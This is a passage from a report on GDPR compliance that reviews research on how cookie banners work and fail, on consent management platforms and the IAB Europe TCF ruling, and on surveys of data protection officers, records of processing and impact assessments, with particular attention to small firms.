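Live visits support this. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, took screenshots of about 2,500 sites in December 2024 and sorted the banners by eye. Of the banners on EU and British sites, 60.6% had both buttons on the first page, twice the archive figure from three months earlier. The samples also differ, since half of the European sites in the live study were the most popular ones. The live study is the better guide to the current level, but the archive study is better for the trend.

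Grossman and colleagues also compared their results with earlier studies, to see which designs had disappeared. Boxes ticked in advance were on 46.5% of banners in one study from 2019 and 56.2% in another. After the Planet49 ruling they almost vanished, and by December 2024 they were on 1.3% of the banners on European sites. Designs that no court or regulator had clearly ruled on did better:

- An "X" that closes the banner without making clear whether the visitor has agreed was on 8.2% of banners on European sites and 17.5% elsewhere.
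- Paywalls, which make visitors either accept tracking or pay, were on 6.3% of European sites. An earlier study had found them on 0.7% of the sites it checked.
- Many banners that met the formal rules still steered the visitor. Using a computer vision model that estimates how strongly each part of an image draws the eye, the researchers found that the accept button stood out most on 38% of them.

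This comparison uses studies with different samples and doesn't isolate the effect of a ruling. But a fall from about half of all banners to about one in a hundred is too large to attribute to sampling. It also suggests that Bamberger and Mulligan's case for open-ended law doesn't apply to most websites, which have no privacy officer. For those sites, a specific ruling seems to have worked better than a general principle.

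### Function: the button often does nothing

Banners do much worse when researchers test whether they work. Bouhoula and colleagues found at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the sites they crawled successfully in 2023. Of the sites with a reject button, 65.4% still had tracking cookies after the crawler clicked it. Of all sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the visitor did anything. The last two percentages cover different groups of sites, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that many banners aren't connected to the site's cookies at all.

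Working reject buttons were the exception in 2023, even allowing for the crawler's errors. The crawler found tracking cookies on 64,828 sites, but it found only about 9% as many sites (5,616) with a reject button and no detected tracking after it was used. This is a rough estimate. The true figure could be higher, because the crawler missed some banners and buttons, or lower, because it also missed some sites that ignored refusals.

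The failure rate was even higher in a later test. In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) examined popular English-language sites that used one of a few leading brands of banner software. When they visited from Ireland in October 2024, 86% of the sites ignored at least one refusal. They suggest that violations are becoming more common, but the comparison with earlier studies doesn't really support this. They failed a site if it ignored the rejection of even one cookie, and they added up the failures from ten rounds of visits, so more sites were bound to fail.

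Banner software can generally block a tracking script only if whoever runs the site labels that script in the site's code and loads the banner's own script before everything else. If they paste in the banner and skip these steps, it looks right and records the visitor's refusal but blocks nothing. This can happen without bad intent. Bouhoula and colleagues attribute ignored refusals to a mixture of ignorance and malice, but crawling a site doesn't reveal which is responsible.

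Withdrawal of consent is harder to test, because the option can be anywhere on a site. Kancherla and colleagues therefore had a person look for it while software recorded the cookies. Between March and June 2024 they tried the 200 most popular sites in a worldwide ranking, of which 158 loaded. Only eight kept a permanent icon on the page for withdrawing consent. Another 32 sent visitors elsewhere, for instance to their browser settings or an email address. Of the 120 sites where the researchers could compare cookies, 69 kept using tracking cookies after withdrawal. Just 36 sites passed the checks on both the interface and the cookies.

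When a visitor accepts cookies, the site may tell dozens of advertising companies, and if the visitor later withdraws consent, those companies need to be told. In a larger sample of 281 sites with banner software, Kancherla and colleagues found 101 where companies that had been told of the consent were not told of its withdrawal. Some of these may be false alarms, because a message sent directly between two companies' servers would not show up in the visitor's browser. Compliance is still worse here than for reject buttons, which are at least visible on the page.

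### Effect: less tracking in the EU

A crawler that marks sites as pass or fail can miss improvement. A site that cuts its trackers from twenty to two still fails, although its visitors are much better off. Counting trackers and comparing the counts with those from a place where the rules don't apply is a better way to see whether the rules have changed what sites do.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) counted the different tracking services that each of the 525 most popular .com sites contacted when visited from ten countries, with any cookie banner left untouched for a minute. Sites contacted an average of 4.8 services when visited from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. In a small test of 36 sites visited from Germany, the number of trackers fell by 48.5% if the visitor ignored the banner.

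The law is the most likely explanation for most of this gap. But advertisers may pay more to track Americans than Spaniards, in which case sites would load more trackers for Americans even if the laws were the same. Two countries are also a small sample of the EU.

The contrast was sharper among local sites. Fewer than half of the most popular German sites contacted any tracker before the visitor had made a choice, compared with 96% of Australian ones. The German figure is not directly comparable with the 73.4% of sites that set tracking cookies too early in Bouhoula and colleagues' study, because Yu and colleagues counted contacts with known outside tracking companies, while Bouhoula and colleagues also counted analytics cookies that a site sets itself. Bouhoula and colleagues' measure is closer to the legal requirement, though contact with outside companies is closer to what people fear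 about tracking.

The cookie rules have probably reduced tracking in the EU, even though most reject buttons failed in tests. Part of the reduction may come from site owners who removed trackers or delayed them until visitors consented, which counting buttons would not detect.

### Popular sites are not small firms

None of these studies specifically sampled SMEs. The researchers chose sites from web traffic rankings, and Yu's and Kancherla's teams took the highest-ranked sites, which very large companies typically own. Dimova and colleagues drew their sites at random from a much longer list, and Grossman and colleagues chose half of their European sites at random, so both samples must include some small firms. However, the Dimova sample includes only sites with archived copies throughout the six-year study period, so it excludes businesses that opened, closed or changed their web address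 during that time.

Bouhoula and colleagues come closest to a comparison by size. They crawled another 20,000 less popular sites and split the potential violations by popularity rank within each country:

| Potential violation | Level | Rank 1,000 | Rank 10,000 | Rank 100,000 | Rank 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site tracks but has no banner | Presence | 24.4% | 34.4% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| Banner has "accept" but no "reject" | Presence | 54.6% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
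| Banner does not mention the tracking | Presence | 16.4% | 30.0% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Tracking starts before any choice | Function | 75.7% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Tracking continues after "reject" | Function | 70.1% | 64.2% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Tracking after the visitor closes the banner | Function | 82.4% | 76.1% | 67.0% | 64.3% |

Less popular sites are more than twice as likely as popular ones to track without any banner, but when they have a reject button, it works more often. Bouhoula and colleagues describe the popular sites as keeping up a façade of compliance while collecting more data. Reject buttons may also work more often on small sites partly because these sites tend to have fewer trackers, so there is less to block and less can go wrong.

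For a visitor who wants to refuse, the trends roughly cancel out. Multiplying the shares in each column gives an estimate of how many tracking sites have a banner with a reject button that works. It comes to about 10 in 100 in the most popular group and 7 in 100 in the least popular one. (This is generous to both groups, because it ignores banners that don't have an accept button.)

Traffic is a poor measure of a firm's size. An online magazine with twelve staff can have far more visitors than a machine-tool maker with 240. But most dentists and hauliers are surely nearer the right-hand side of the table than the left, and some have too few visitors to appear in any ranking. If the pattern continues beyond rank 500,000, the most common failing of small firms' websites is having no banner or one without a reject button. Elaborate banners that ignore visitors' choices are more typical of large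 sites.

### The proposed browser signal

The European Commission has proposed letting visitors set a preference once, for example in the browser, instead of answering a banner on each site. The browser would send the preference to every site as a signal that the site must respect. The proposal is Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus on data, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Commission published it in November 2025 in the same package as the AI amendments (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but it is a separate law and not yet in force.

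Dimova and colleagues support the signal because it would reduce the differences between banners and simplify supervision. It would help most with presence, since a small firm would no longer have to design or buy a fair choice. It would help less with function, because the firm would still have to connect the signal to its tracking scripts, a step that often goes wrong now. Failures would at least be easier to catch, because a regulator's crawler could send the same "no" to every site without first finding a button.

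The signal's prospects have worsened this year. In June the Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved to delete the article after intensive lobbying, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. In September, 19 civil society organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU institutions to keep it, according to the *Open Letter* published by the Austrian privacy group noyb.

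The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October still contains no duty for browsers, and its changes to banners are more modest. After a visitor refuses, a site would have to wait four months before asking again, and cookies for some purposes, such as measuring ads that don't depend on the visitor's profile, would need no consent, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

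None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament could still restore the signal. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until that process ends, the logistics company's website needs the same banner as before.

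## Buying compliance: the record of consent management platforms

Most firms get their cookie banner from a consent management platform (CMP), which is software they buy or download to show the banner and record each visitor's choice. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 254,148 popular websites in 31 countries and found that CMPs supplied at least 67% of the banners. In principle, CMPs solve the fixed-cost problem, because one supplier can work out what the law requires once and spread the cost over thousands of customers. In 2021 Cookiebot, one of the market leaders, charged a small website 9 euros a month.

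### How a CMP works

Suppose the logistics company's office manager signs up for a CMP:

1. The manager receives a few lines of code and pastes them into the website. From then on, every visitor's browser fetches the banner from the CMP's server.
2. The CMP has already set the defaults, such as which buttons appear, how prominent they are and which advertising companies the banner names. The manager can change many of these settings or leave them alone.
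3. Many CMPs scan the site for trackers and sort them by purpose. Somebody still has to make sure that the banner controls each tracker.
4. When a visitor arrives, the CMP can pick a banner to suit the visitor's country, as *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes.
5. The visitor clicks. The CMP stores the choice, blocks or releases the trackers, and makes the choice available to other companies' code on the page, according to *One String to Rule Them All* (2026).

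On sites that sell advertising space, the last step often follows a shared standard, the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), run by IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising. The CMP records the visitor's choice as a coded line of text, the TC String, which advertising companies can read. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites a study of the five largest CMPs in which the median banner asked for consent on behalf of 315 companies. If the visitor refuses, the site may still contact the advertisers and attach the refusal, leaving them to discard the data. Yu and colleagues call this a fundamental design flaw.

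The products differ a good deal. Nouwens and colleagues distinguish subscription services, simple plug-ins for website software such as WordPress, banners built into online shop platforms, and free open-source scripts.

### Who is legally responsible

The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The usual division for a cookie banner looks like this:

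| Step | Who carries it out | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool and its settings | Site owner | Site owner, as controller |
| Showing the banner and storing the choice | CMP | Site owner; the CMP usually only as processor |
| Writing the choice into a TC String | CMP, under IAB Europe's rules | IAB Europe and the participants in its framework, as joint controllers |
| Blocking or releasing trackers | CMP and the site's own code | Site owner |
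| Using the data for advertising | Advertising companies | Those companies; the site owner also answers for letting them collect it |

So the logistics company can't pass its liability to the supplier by buying a banner. In a case that Yu and colleagues describe, Lower Saxony's data protection authority acted against a web publisher whose banner offered "Accept all", "Accept & close x" and "Settings". The administrative court in Hannover ruled that these options were not enough for valid consent.

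Whether CMPs should share the responsibility is disputed. IAB Europe classes them as processors, but Santos, Nouwens and colleagues (2021) argue in *What are Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR* that a CMP's role depends on what it does. According to Nouwens and colleagues' summary of the argument, a CMP acts as a controller when it adds its own tracking, automatically sorts a site's trackers by purpose, or fills the banner with a ready-made list of advertising companies. These are decisions about other people's data that a small customer is unlikely to review. The argument doesn't apply to someone who only publishes free code and never handles a visitor's data.

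### The market and its compliance rates

In their archive study, Dimova and colleagues also looked for 18 CMPs. The share of sites using one rose from 11.60% in 2018 to 40.29% in 2024. Market shares in the table are percentages of the sites that used a CMP, and a reject option counts even if it is on the banner's second page.

| Tool | Market share, 2018 | Market share, 2024 | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
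|---|---|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 10.32% | 23.81% | 55.16% |
| OneTrust | 0.83% | 20.03% | 49.19% |
| Google Funding Choices | – | at most 15.88% | – |
| Cookies Consent (open source) | 53.19% | 5.94% | 13.39% |
| No CMP | – | – | 26.69% |

Dimova and colleagues put the combined share of Cookiebot, OneTrust and Google at 61.85% in 2024, although their separate figures for the three add up to 59.72%. Both numbers are probably too high, because some sites use Google's product only to deal with ad blockers. Nouwens and colleagues counted 115 CMPs and found a less concentrated market, with the top three holding about 37%.

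They also set a stricter test. A banner passed if "accept" and "reject" were about equally prominent on the first page, no optional box was ticked in advance, and visitors could reach more detailed choices. Of all banners, 15% passed. The rate was 65% for the banner built into Shopify, a platform for online shops, 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics (which had bought Cookiebot), 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano. These rates are upper limits, since the test did not check whether the buttons worked.

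CMPs do better on withdrawal of consent. In *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024), an earlier version of Kancherla and colleagues' study, 43 of 56 sites with a CMP offered an acceptably easy way to withdraw, compared with 32 of 105 without one. However, these sites were among the 200 most popular in the world, so their owners could afford help with installation.

### Did site owners or platforms drive the improvement?

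Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners drove the spread of reject buttons and that CMPs did little. Their main evidence is that the share of banners with a reject option changed similarly over time on sites with and without a CMP. If CMPs had driven the change, reject buttons should have spread faster among their customers. If a major CMP had stopped supporting banners without reject buttons, all its customers' sites should have had them, but no major CMP ever came close to that. This was true even among new customers, for whom a CMP could easily have set better defaults. At OneTrust, the share of sites with a reject button rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022, after the privacy group noyb had complained to the site owners rather than to OneTrust.

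This is decent evidence that the platforms didn't force the change, but weaker evidence that they had no influence. The two groups could have followed the same path because both were responding to the same fines, with CMPs improving their products and other owners rewriting their own banners. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise of 2022, and the data don't show whether the company or its customers caused it. In at least one case, the supplier clearly made the change. The CMP in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* introduced a separate three-button banner for GDPR countries in August 2022, where visitors had previously seen its general banner.

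Nouwens and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that CMPs are powerful. In their data, the choice of CMP explained 17.8% of the variation in whether a banner passed, while the existence of official guidance explained 0.8% and the site's popularity 0.1%. The two conclusions are compatible because Dimova and colleagues studied change over time, while Nouwens and colleagues studied why banners differ at one moment. Perhaps the owner decides to act and the tool largely determines the result.

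Switching between tools could account for part of the improvement even if no tool got better. Cookiebot and OneTrust together gained about 33 points of market share, and Cookies Consent lost 47. If every tool had always had its 2024 reject rate, moving 33 points of the market from Cookies Consent to the other two would have raised the average reject rate among CMP customers by about 12 points. By this rough estimate, much could depend on which tool owners choose, a decision they make once and then forget.

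Differences between CMPs may partly reflect self-selection, because owners who care about privacy may pick a better CMP and would have had a better banner anyway. Country matters too, because some CMPs sell mostly in their home market. But neither explains Shopify's 65% pass rate well. Merchants join Shopify to run a shop and get the banner with it, so they are unlikely to be unusually keen on privacy. Geography can't explain the rate either, because no country in the study had an overall pass rate above 28%. The most likely reason is a good default that busy shopkeepers left alone. Bundling alone doesn't produce compliance, since Shoptet, a Czech shop platform that also supplies its own banner, reached only 27%.

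### What the installation process encourages

The default settings matter if most customers keep them. In 2021, Toth, Bielova and Roca installed ten services from five companies as a site owner would, putting each on its own empty website and keeping the suggested settings (*On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, 2022).

Six of the ten default banners made "accept" stand out more than "reject", and a seventh had no reject button on its first page. Quantcast's free service listed all 751 advertising companies then registered with IAB Europe. The site owner could add another 641 from a Google list with one click but had to remove unwanted companies by hand. Several other services listed only the companies they had found on the site, which shows that Quantcast's long list was not technically necessary.

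The empty websites needed no banner, so they were a good test of the scanners that many CMPs offer. CookiePro, a OneTrust brand, still rated the empty site it scanned "High Risk" for having no banner or privacy notice, then suggested paid plans. After its scan, Cookie Script also urged the owner to add a banner. An office manager who doesn't know the rules would find such a warning hard to ignore.

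Scans can also miss real trackers. Scans often ran only once a month, so a tracker that the owner added the day after a scan could be missing from the banner for weeks. Daily scans from Cookiebot cost an extra 62 euros a month, several times the price of the basic subscription.

Toth and colleagues see a conflict of interest behind much of this. Consent management platforms sell legal compliance, but they also sell high consent rates, because their customers want data. Crownpeak advertised its banners as "Made for Marketers" and contrasted them with rivals made for compliance. CookiePro let customers test two banners to see which got more people to agree. In four experiments that Nouwens and colleagues reviewed, removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 13 to 30 percentage points, so a supplier that insisted on a fair banner could lose customers to one that didn't.

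Toth and colleagues studied the installation screens but not the people using them, so they can't say how many owners the screens misled. OneTrust and LiveRamp refused to give access to their services for research, and some of the defaults have probably changed since 2021. Still, both Cookiebot versions the team tested had a reject button by default, though a less prominent one. Three years later, Dimova and colleagues found a reject option on only 55% of Cookiebot banners. Even allowing for detection errors, many customers must have removed the button or kept an older design, both of which the company allowed.

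### Why owners choose a particular tool

Site owners seem to choose tools for convenience. For *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022), Utz, Amft and colleagues surveyed 395 people who build or maintain websites about ten common functions, such as embedded videos. Respondents used outside services mainly because they were easy to integrate, and considered privacy mostly where laws or guidelines demanded it. The survey wasn't about CMPs, which people buy because of a law, but the same kind of people install them. Dimova and colleagues also cite interviews in which many owners didn't know what technologies were on their pages and relied on a CMP's scan to find out.

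Price probably also matters. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that Usercentrics is more common on the most popular sites because its cheapest plan cost 50 euros a month, while CookieYes had a free version. OneTrust is also concentrated among popular sites. A small firm is therefore more likely to use a tool like CookieYes, where 8% of banners passed, than OneTrust, where 41% did. But 54% passed with Tarteaucitron, a free French open-source script, so a small budget doesn't rule out a good banner.

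According to Cookie Information's *Cookie Compliance in the Denmark Trends and Insights 2024* (2024), Google requires European users of its advertising and analytics services to install a CMP. Google tightened enforcement from late 2023, when it introduced a new version of the tool that sites use to pass it visitors' consent choices. Cookie Information sells CMPs, so it has a commercial interest in stressing this requirement. If it is right, the logistics company needs a CMP to keep its visitor statistics, whatever it thinks of the GDPR. The timing also fits the second jump in reject buttons, which began in December 2023 and which Dimova and colleagues could not firmly explain, but the link is only a guess, because a rule that sites must have a CMP need not change the buttons on it.

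### The IAB Europe case

A CMP can only be as lawful as the standard it implements. On 2 February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority found that the most important standard, IAB Europe's framework, broke the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros and gave it two months to submit a corrective plan. The other European authorities concerned endorsed the decision, according to the Belgian authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025).

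The dispute depended on whether the TC String is personal data. The string is a coded list of preferences and contains no name, but SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* explains that the CMP also places a cookie on the visitor's device, and that the string and cookie together can be linked to an IP address. If the string is personal data, the GDPR applies to the record of a visitor's refusal as well as to the tracking they refused, and a controller must answer for that record. IAB Europe argued that it wasn't a controller because it only wrote the standard.

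IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which put questions to the EU's Court of Justice in September 2022. While those questions were pending, the Belgian authority approved IAB Europe's plan, and both IAB Europe and the complainants appealed against the approval.

On 7 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against IAB Europe on both main points. The string is personal data where someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and IAB Europe is a joint controller, even though it never sees the data, because it helps to decide how and why CMPs record preferences. According to Hogan Lovells' *IAB Europe and the allocation of liabilities for the TCF*, the Court held that IAB Europe's responsibility covers the recording of preferences but not what advertisers do afterwards, unless it helps to determine that too.

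The Market Court followed this reasoning on 14 May 2025. It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine. It rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the auctions in which advertisers bid to show someone an ad. Both sides presented the ruling as a success. IAB Europe stressed that the court had annulled the decision, while *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, by the complainants' lawyers Debusseré and Roex, denied that it had. The complainants have the better case on the substance, since the fine stands and so does the regulator's 2022 interpretation of the law on TC Strings.

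The rulings don't settle the legal position of CMPs, because the cases weren't brought against CMPs or their customers. In 2026 Dimova and colleagues were still calling for greater legal accountability for CMPs. A website that uses the framework is still responsible, because IAB Europe is a joint controller with the participants.

### How one flaw reaches every customer

The framework was in use on roughly 13,000 of the sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined, or about one in nine of those with a CMP. Its rules apply to all of them, so each inherited the legal problem the Belgian authority identified in 2022. A site owner could stop using the framework, perhaps losing some advertising income, but could not fix it. IAB Europe could fix it, but the legal question took more than three years to settle. The logistics company sells no advertising space, so it doesn't need the framework, though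 its CMP may have switched it on by default.

Individual products also spread their flaws to the sites that use them. In January 2021 Toth and colleagues found that Quantcast's banner set a tracking cookie before the visitor had chosen anything. They had added no trackers of their own, so the consent tool itself had set the unlawful cookie. An owner who had checked every other script on the site would still have been in breach. *One String to Rule Them All* cites several studies in which CMPs recorded consent before the visitor had answered or after the visitor had withdrawn it. In such cases the advertiser receives a consent record that looks valid but is false.

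A supplier's fix reaches its customers' websites as fast as a fault does. Quantcast changed its script on 5 March 2021, and the cookie no longer appeared without consent. No customer had to do anything, because each visitor's browser fetches the current script from the supplier. Nouwens and colleagues therefore want regulators to change many websites at once through CMPs instead of pursuing one website at a time. By their figures, the three largest suppliers provide the banners on about 17% of all the websites they studied.

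## Data protection officers, records and access requests: duties outsiders cannot easily see

Unlike the cookie banner, most of the logistics company's GDPR duties leave little or no trace outside the firm:

| Duty | What an outsider can see | Who can tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | The banner, and the cookies after each choice | Anyone with a crawler |
| Data protection officer | Contact details | The officer, the management and the regulator |
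| Records of how the firm uses personal data | Nothing | The firm, and the regulator if it asks |
| Data protection impact assessment | Usually nothing | The firm, and the regulator if it asks |
| Answers to access requests | The answer, for whoever sent the request | The sender, in part |

So most of the evidence on officers, records and assessments comes from surveys of the people who do this work, or of their employers.

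### When an organisation needs a data protection officer

A data protection officer (DPO) advises an organisation on data protection law, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the regulator and with people whose data it holds. Article 37 of the GDPR requires a DPO for:

- public authorities and bodies, except courts acting as courts
- organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale
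- organisations whose core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions

Whether an organisation needs a data protection officer does not depend on how many staff it has. A village council needs one, while a machine-tool maker with 240 staff probably doesn't. The logistics company probably doesn't either, because its core activity is moving goods.

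Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes further than Article 37 by requiring a business to appoint a DPO if at least 20 of its people constantly process personal data by computer. The rule can cover an accountancy firm with 25 staff, but usually not a bakery of that size. On 4 December 2025 the federal Chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided that Germany should drop the rule and rely on Article 37 alone. BvD, the German DPOs' professional association, objected in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) that firms would keep all their other duties and have to pay for legal advice instead. BvD's members stand to lose work, but the association is right that a firm without a DPO must still obey the rest of the GDPR.

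### Independence and the external officer

An organisation may not tell its DPO how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The DPO must report directly to the highest level of management. They may have other duties, provided these don't create a conflict of interest. In X-Fab Dresden (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the DPO's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because the DPO would be checking their own decisions.

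In a small firm, this rules out most of the people who could do the job. If the logistics company needed a DPO, neither the owner nor the office manager who chose the CV software and runs the payroll could serve. A dispatcher might be free of conflicts but would have to learn the law and criticise the boss.

The GDPR lets organisations hire an outside data protection officer (DPO) under a service contract, and lets company groups and public bodies share one. In a 2023 survey by European regulators, about 30% of DPOs were not on the organisation's staff, and about a third served several organisations.

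An external DPO can bring expertise that the firm could not afford full-time, but perhaps not much attention. A DPO who works 1,600 hours a year and has 80 clients would have 20 hours a year for each, to cover training, questions, document reviews and any visits. Several regulators worried that external DPOs were taking on too many clients. They also found conflicts of interest created by outsourcing. Some law firms defended clients in court over data protection while serving as their DPO. One person was DPO for both a company and a supplier that the company was supposed to monitor.

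### What the regulators found

The survey was part of a joint action by 25 data protection authorities. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs, and 17,490 completed the questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the authorities coordinate their work, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

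Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations that replied admitted to having no DPO although they needed one. The EDPB thinks this is highly unlikely to be the true number, and checks by individual regulators suggest the same. In 2022 the authority in Slovenia, a country of about two million people, found that roughly 520 public bodies had not told it who their DPO was, though many of them may have had one. The same year, the French authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO. One regulator found public bodies that wrongly believed the duty didn't apply to them.

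Where a DPO exists, the role is often secondary to other work. In the median country, 46% of DPOs worked full-time. Of the DPOs who answered for themselves, about one in six could spend no more than a tenth of their working hours on the role. In the median country, a quarter of DPOs received more than 32 hours of training a year and 4% received none.

DPOs' independence was also doubtful in some countries. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said their DPO belonged to top management. In the median country, 17% said the DPO took part in decisions about how to use personal data, and 14% said the DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

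In the survey, the four authorities that questioned only private organisations found that 91% considered their DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% for the six that questioned only public ones. Public-sector DPOs were also about half as likely to have a budget. This is a bad sign for small municipalities and schools, which must appoint a DPO. However, the authorities did not ask about size, so the survey can't show whether small organisations do worse than large ones.

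The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results encouraging. Most respondents said that their DPO had the necessary skills, clear tasks and enough resources.

### Who answered the questionnaire

About 35% of the organisations contacted replied, but only 12% of the DPOs. Organisations that neglect data protection were probably less likely to answer, and those that did answer were describing their own compliance to regulators. DPOs gave a gloomier picture:

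| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation has a written description of the DPO's tasks | 86% | 71% |
| It follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The DPO is involved in every data protection issue | 28% | 21% |

Part of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities contacted either organisations or DPOs, not both. But DPOs have a reason to make their work look good, so the real situation could be worse than either column shows.

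Six authorities, including those of Spain and the Netherlands, sent the questionnaire to every DPO registered with them, so their samples could not include organisations that had never appointed one. An external DPO with dozens of clients may have answered only once, which would make shared DPOs look rarer than they are.

The EDPB gave each country's result equal weight in its European averages, although one authority collected 10,257 of the 17,490 replies and another only ten. This stops one country from dominating, but it also means that a few replies can affect an average as much as ten thousand do.

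### What privacy professionals say about other companies

The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement and had brought more than 800 cases by early 2024, surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals working in European companies. In its *DPO survey* (2024), 74% said that an on-site inspection of an average company handling user data would find "relevant violations".

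This is an opinion about other people's employers, not a measured rate of violations. It is also less damning than it sounds, because a company can follow most of the rules and still have a violation that an inspector would find. In the same survey, 59% believed that most companies "mostly" comply with the GDPR's core rules, and most respondents thought the law had significantly improved how companies handle data.

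The answers about respondents' own experience are more useful. Sales and marketing staff had pressed 46% of them to limit compliance, and senior managers had pressed 32%. The regulators' figure of 14% for instructions is much lower, partly because people can apply pressure without giving an instruction, and perhaps also because employers filled in most of the regulators' questionnaires. Of noyb's respondents, 51% found it difficult to get suppliers from outside Europe to provide compliant products. A small firm that buys standard software has even less bargaining power.

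In July 2025 noyb ran a second survey, asking which parts of the GDPR cause the most work and which protect people. It recruited respondents through its social media accounts and a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers. After discarding incomplete answers and people whose companies the GDPR doesn't cover, it had 510 left out of 1,190. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* and PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork not fewer rights* report the results:

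| Duty | Workload | Protection for people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of processing | Highest | Opinions split, leaning towards useful |
| Impact assessments | Second highest | Limited |
| Security | High | Very useful |
| Privacy notices | High | Very useful |
| Access requests | Fairly low | Very useful |
| Having a DPO | Low | Useful, according to respondents who were mostly DPOs |

The respondents rated contracts with data processors especially badly. The GDPR requires such a contract whenever a supplier handles personal data on a firm's behalf, as the vendor of the CV software probably does for the logistics company. The customer is supposed to give the instructions, but 85% of respondents agreed that suppliers often dictate the terms, and 80% regarded the contracts as hardly enforceable "paper compliance".

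The survey respondents follow a privacy campaign group, so they are probably keener on data protection than their colleagues. They also overestimated their hours, with totals that exceeded a realistic working week, so only the ranking is usable. Most worked in organisations with at least 500 staff. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered a DPO, but noyb puts the number of EU businesses at 30 million. Even if every registered organisation were a business, only about one in forty businesses would have a DPO. Surveys of DPOs therefore leave out nearly all small firms.

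### Records and impact assessments in small firms

Article 30 of the GDPR requires an organisation to record each way it uses personal data: the purpose, the people concerned, who receives the data and, where possible, when the organisation will delete it. The logistics company would have entries for payroll, job applications and customer contacts, among others.

The GDPR's record-keeping exemption for firms with fewer than 250 staff covers only occasional processing that involves no sensitive data, as PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees* explains. Monthly payroll is not occasional, and a sick note is health data, so nearly every employer has to keep at least a short record.

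In noyb's second survey, 43% of the professionals in companies with fewer than 250 staff spent more than a fifth of their time on records. Most of these companies are legally obliged to keep records, so the figure doesn't support noyb's conclusion that firms keep them even when the law doesn't require it, and that a wider exemption would have little impact. Nor does it support PPC Land's report that 43% kept records voluntarily. The companies are also unusual for their size because they have someone working on data protection. The survey doesn't show how many ordinary small firms have a record, or whether anyone consults it.

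An impact assessment is a more demanding document. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must describe the plan, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. Using software that ranks job applicants would probably require one.

Of the professionals who worked for organisations that decide how to use data, 82% told noyb that risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. The word "predefined" suggests they meant that organisations settle the conclusion before assessing the risks, so the assessment changes nothing. A favourable result alone doesn't prove this, because an organisation may have fixed the problems while planning the project or dropped its worst ideas before anyone wrote an assessment.

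In the regulators' survey, about a third of respondents in the median country also said that the DPO drafted and carried out the impact assessments. The law gives this task to the organisation and asks the DPO only for advice. A small firm with an external DPO may be tempted to let that person both write and approve the assessment. The manager may then know as little about it as the caterers in Yapp and Fairman's study knew about the hazard plans that inspectors had helped them write.

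### The wider exemption from record-keeping

The EU is about to relax the duty to keep records. In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the exemption limit from 250 to 750 staff, and negotiators from the Parliament and the Council later raised it to 1,000. The Parliament adopted the change in late November 2026 as part of the Omnibus IV package, but the Council must still formally approve it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

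For a firm with 40 staff, the change in the exemption's conditions matters more than the new limit, which mainly affects mid-sized companies. The exemption will no longer depend on whether processing is occasional, only on whether it is likely to create a high risk. The logistics company could stop keeping records of how it processes payroll and customer contact data, but would probably still need an entry for the CV software.

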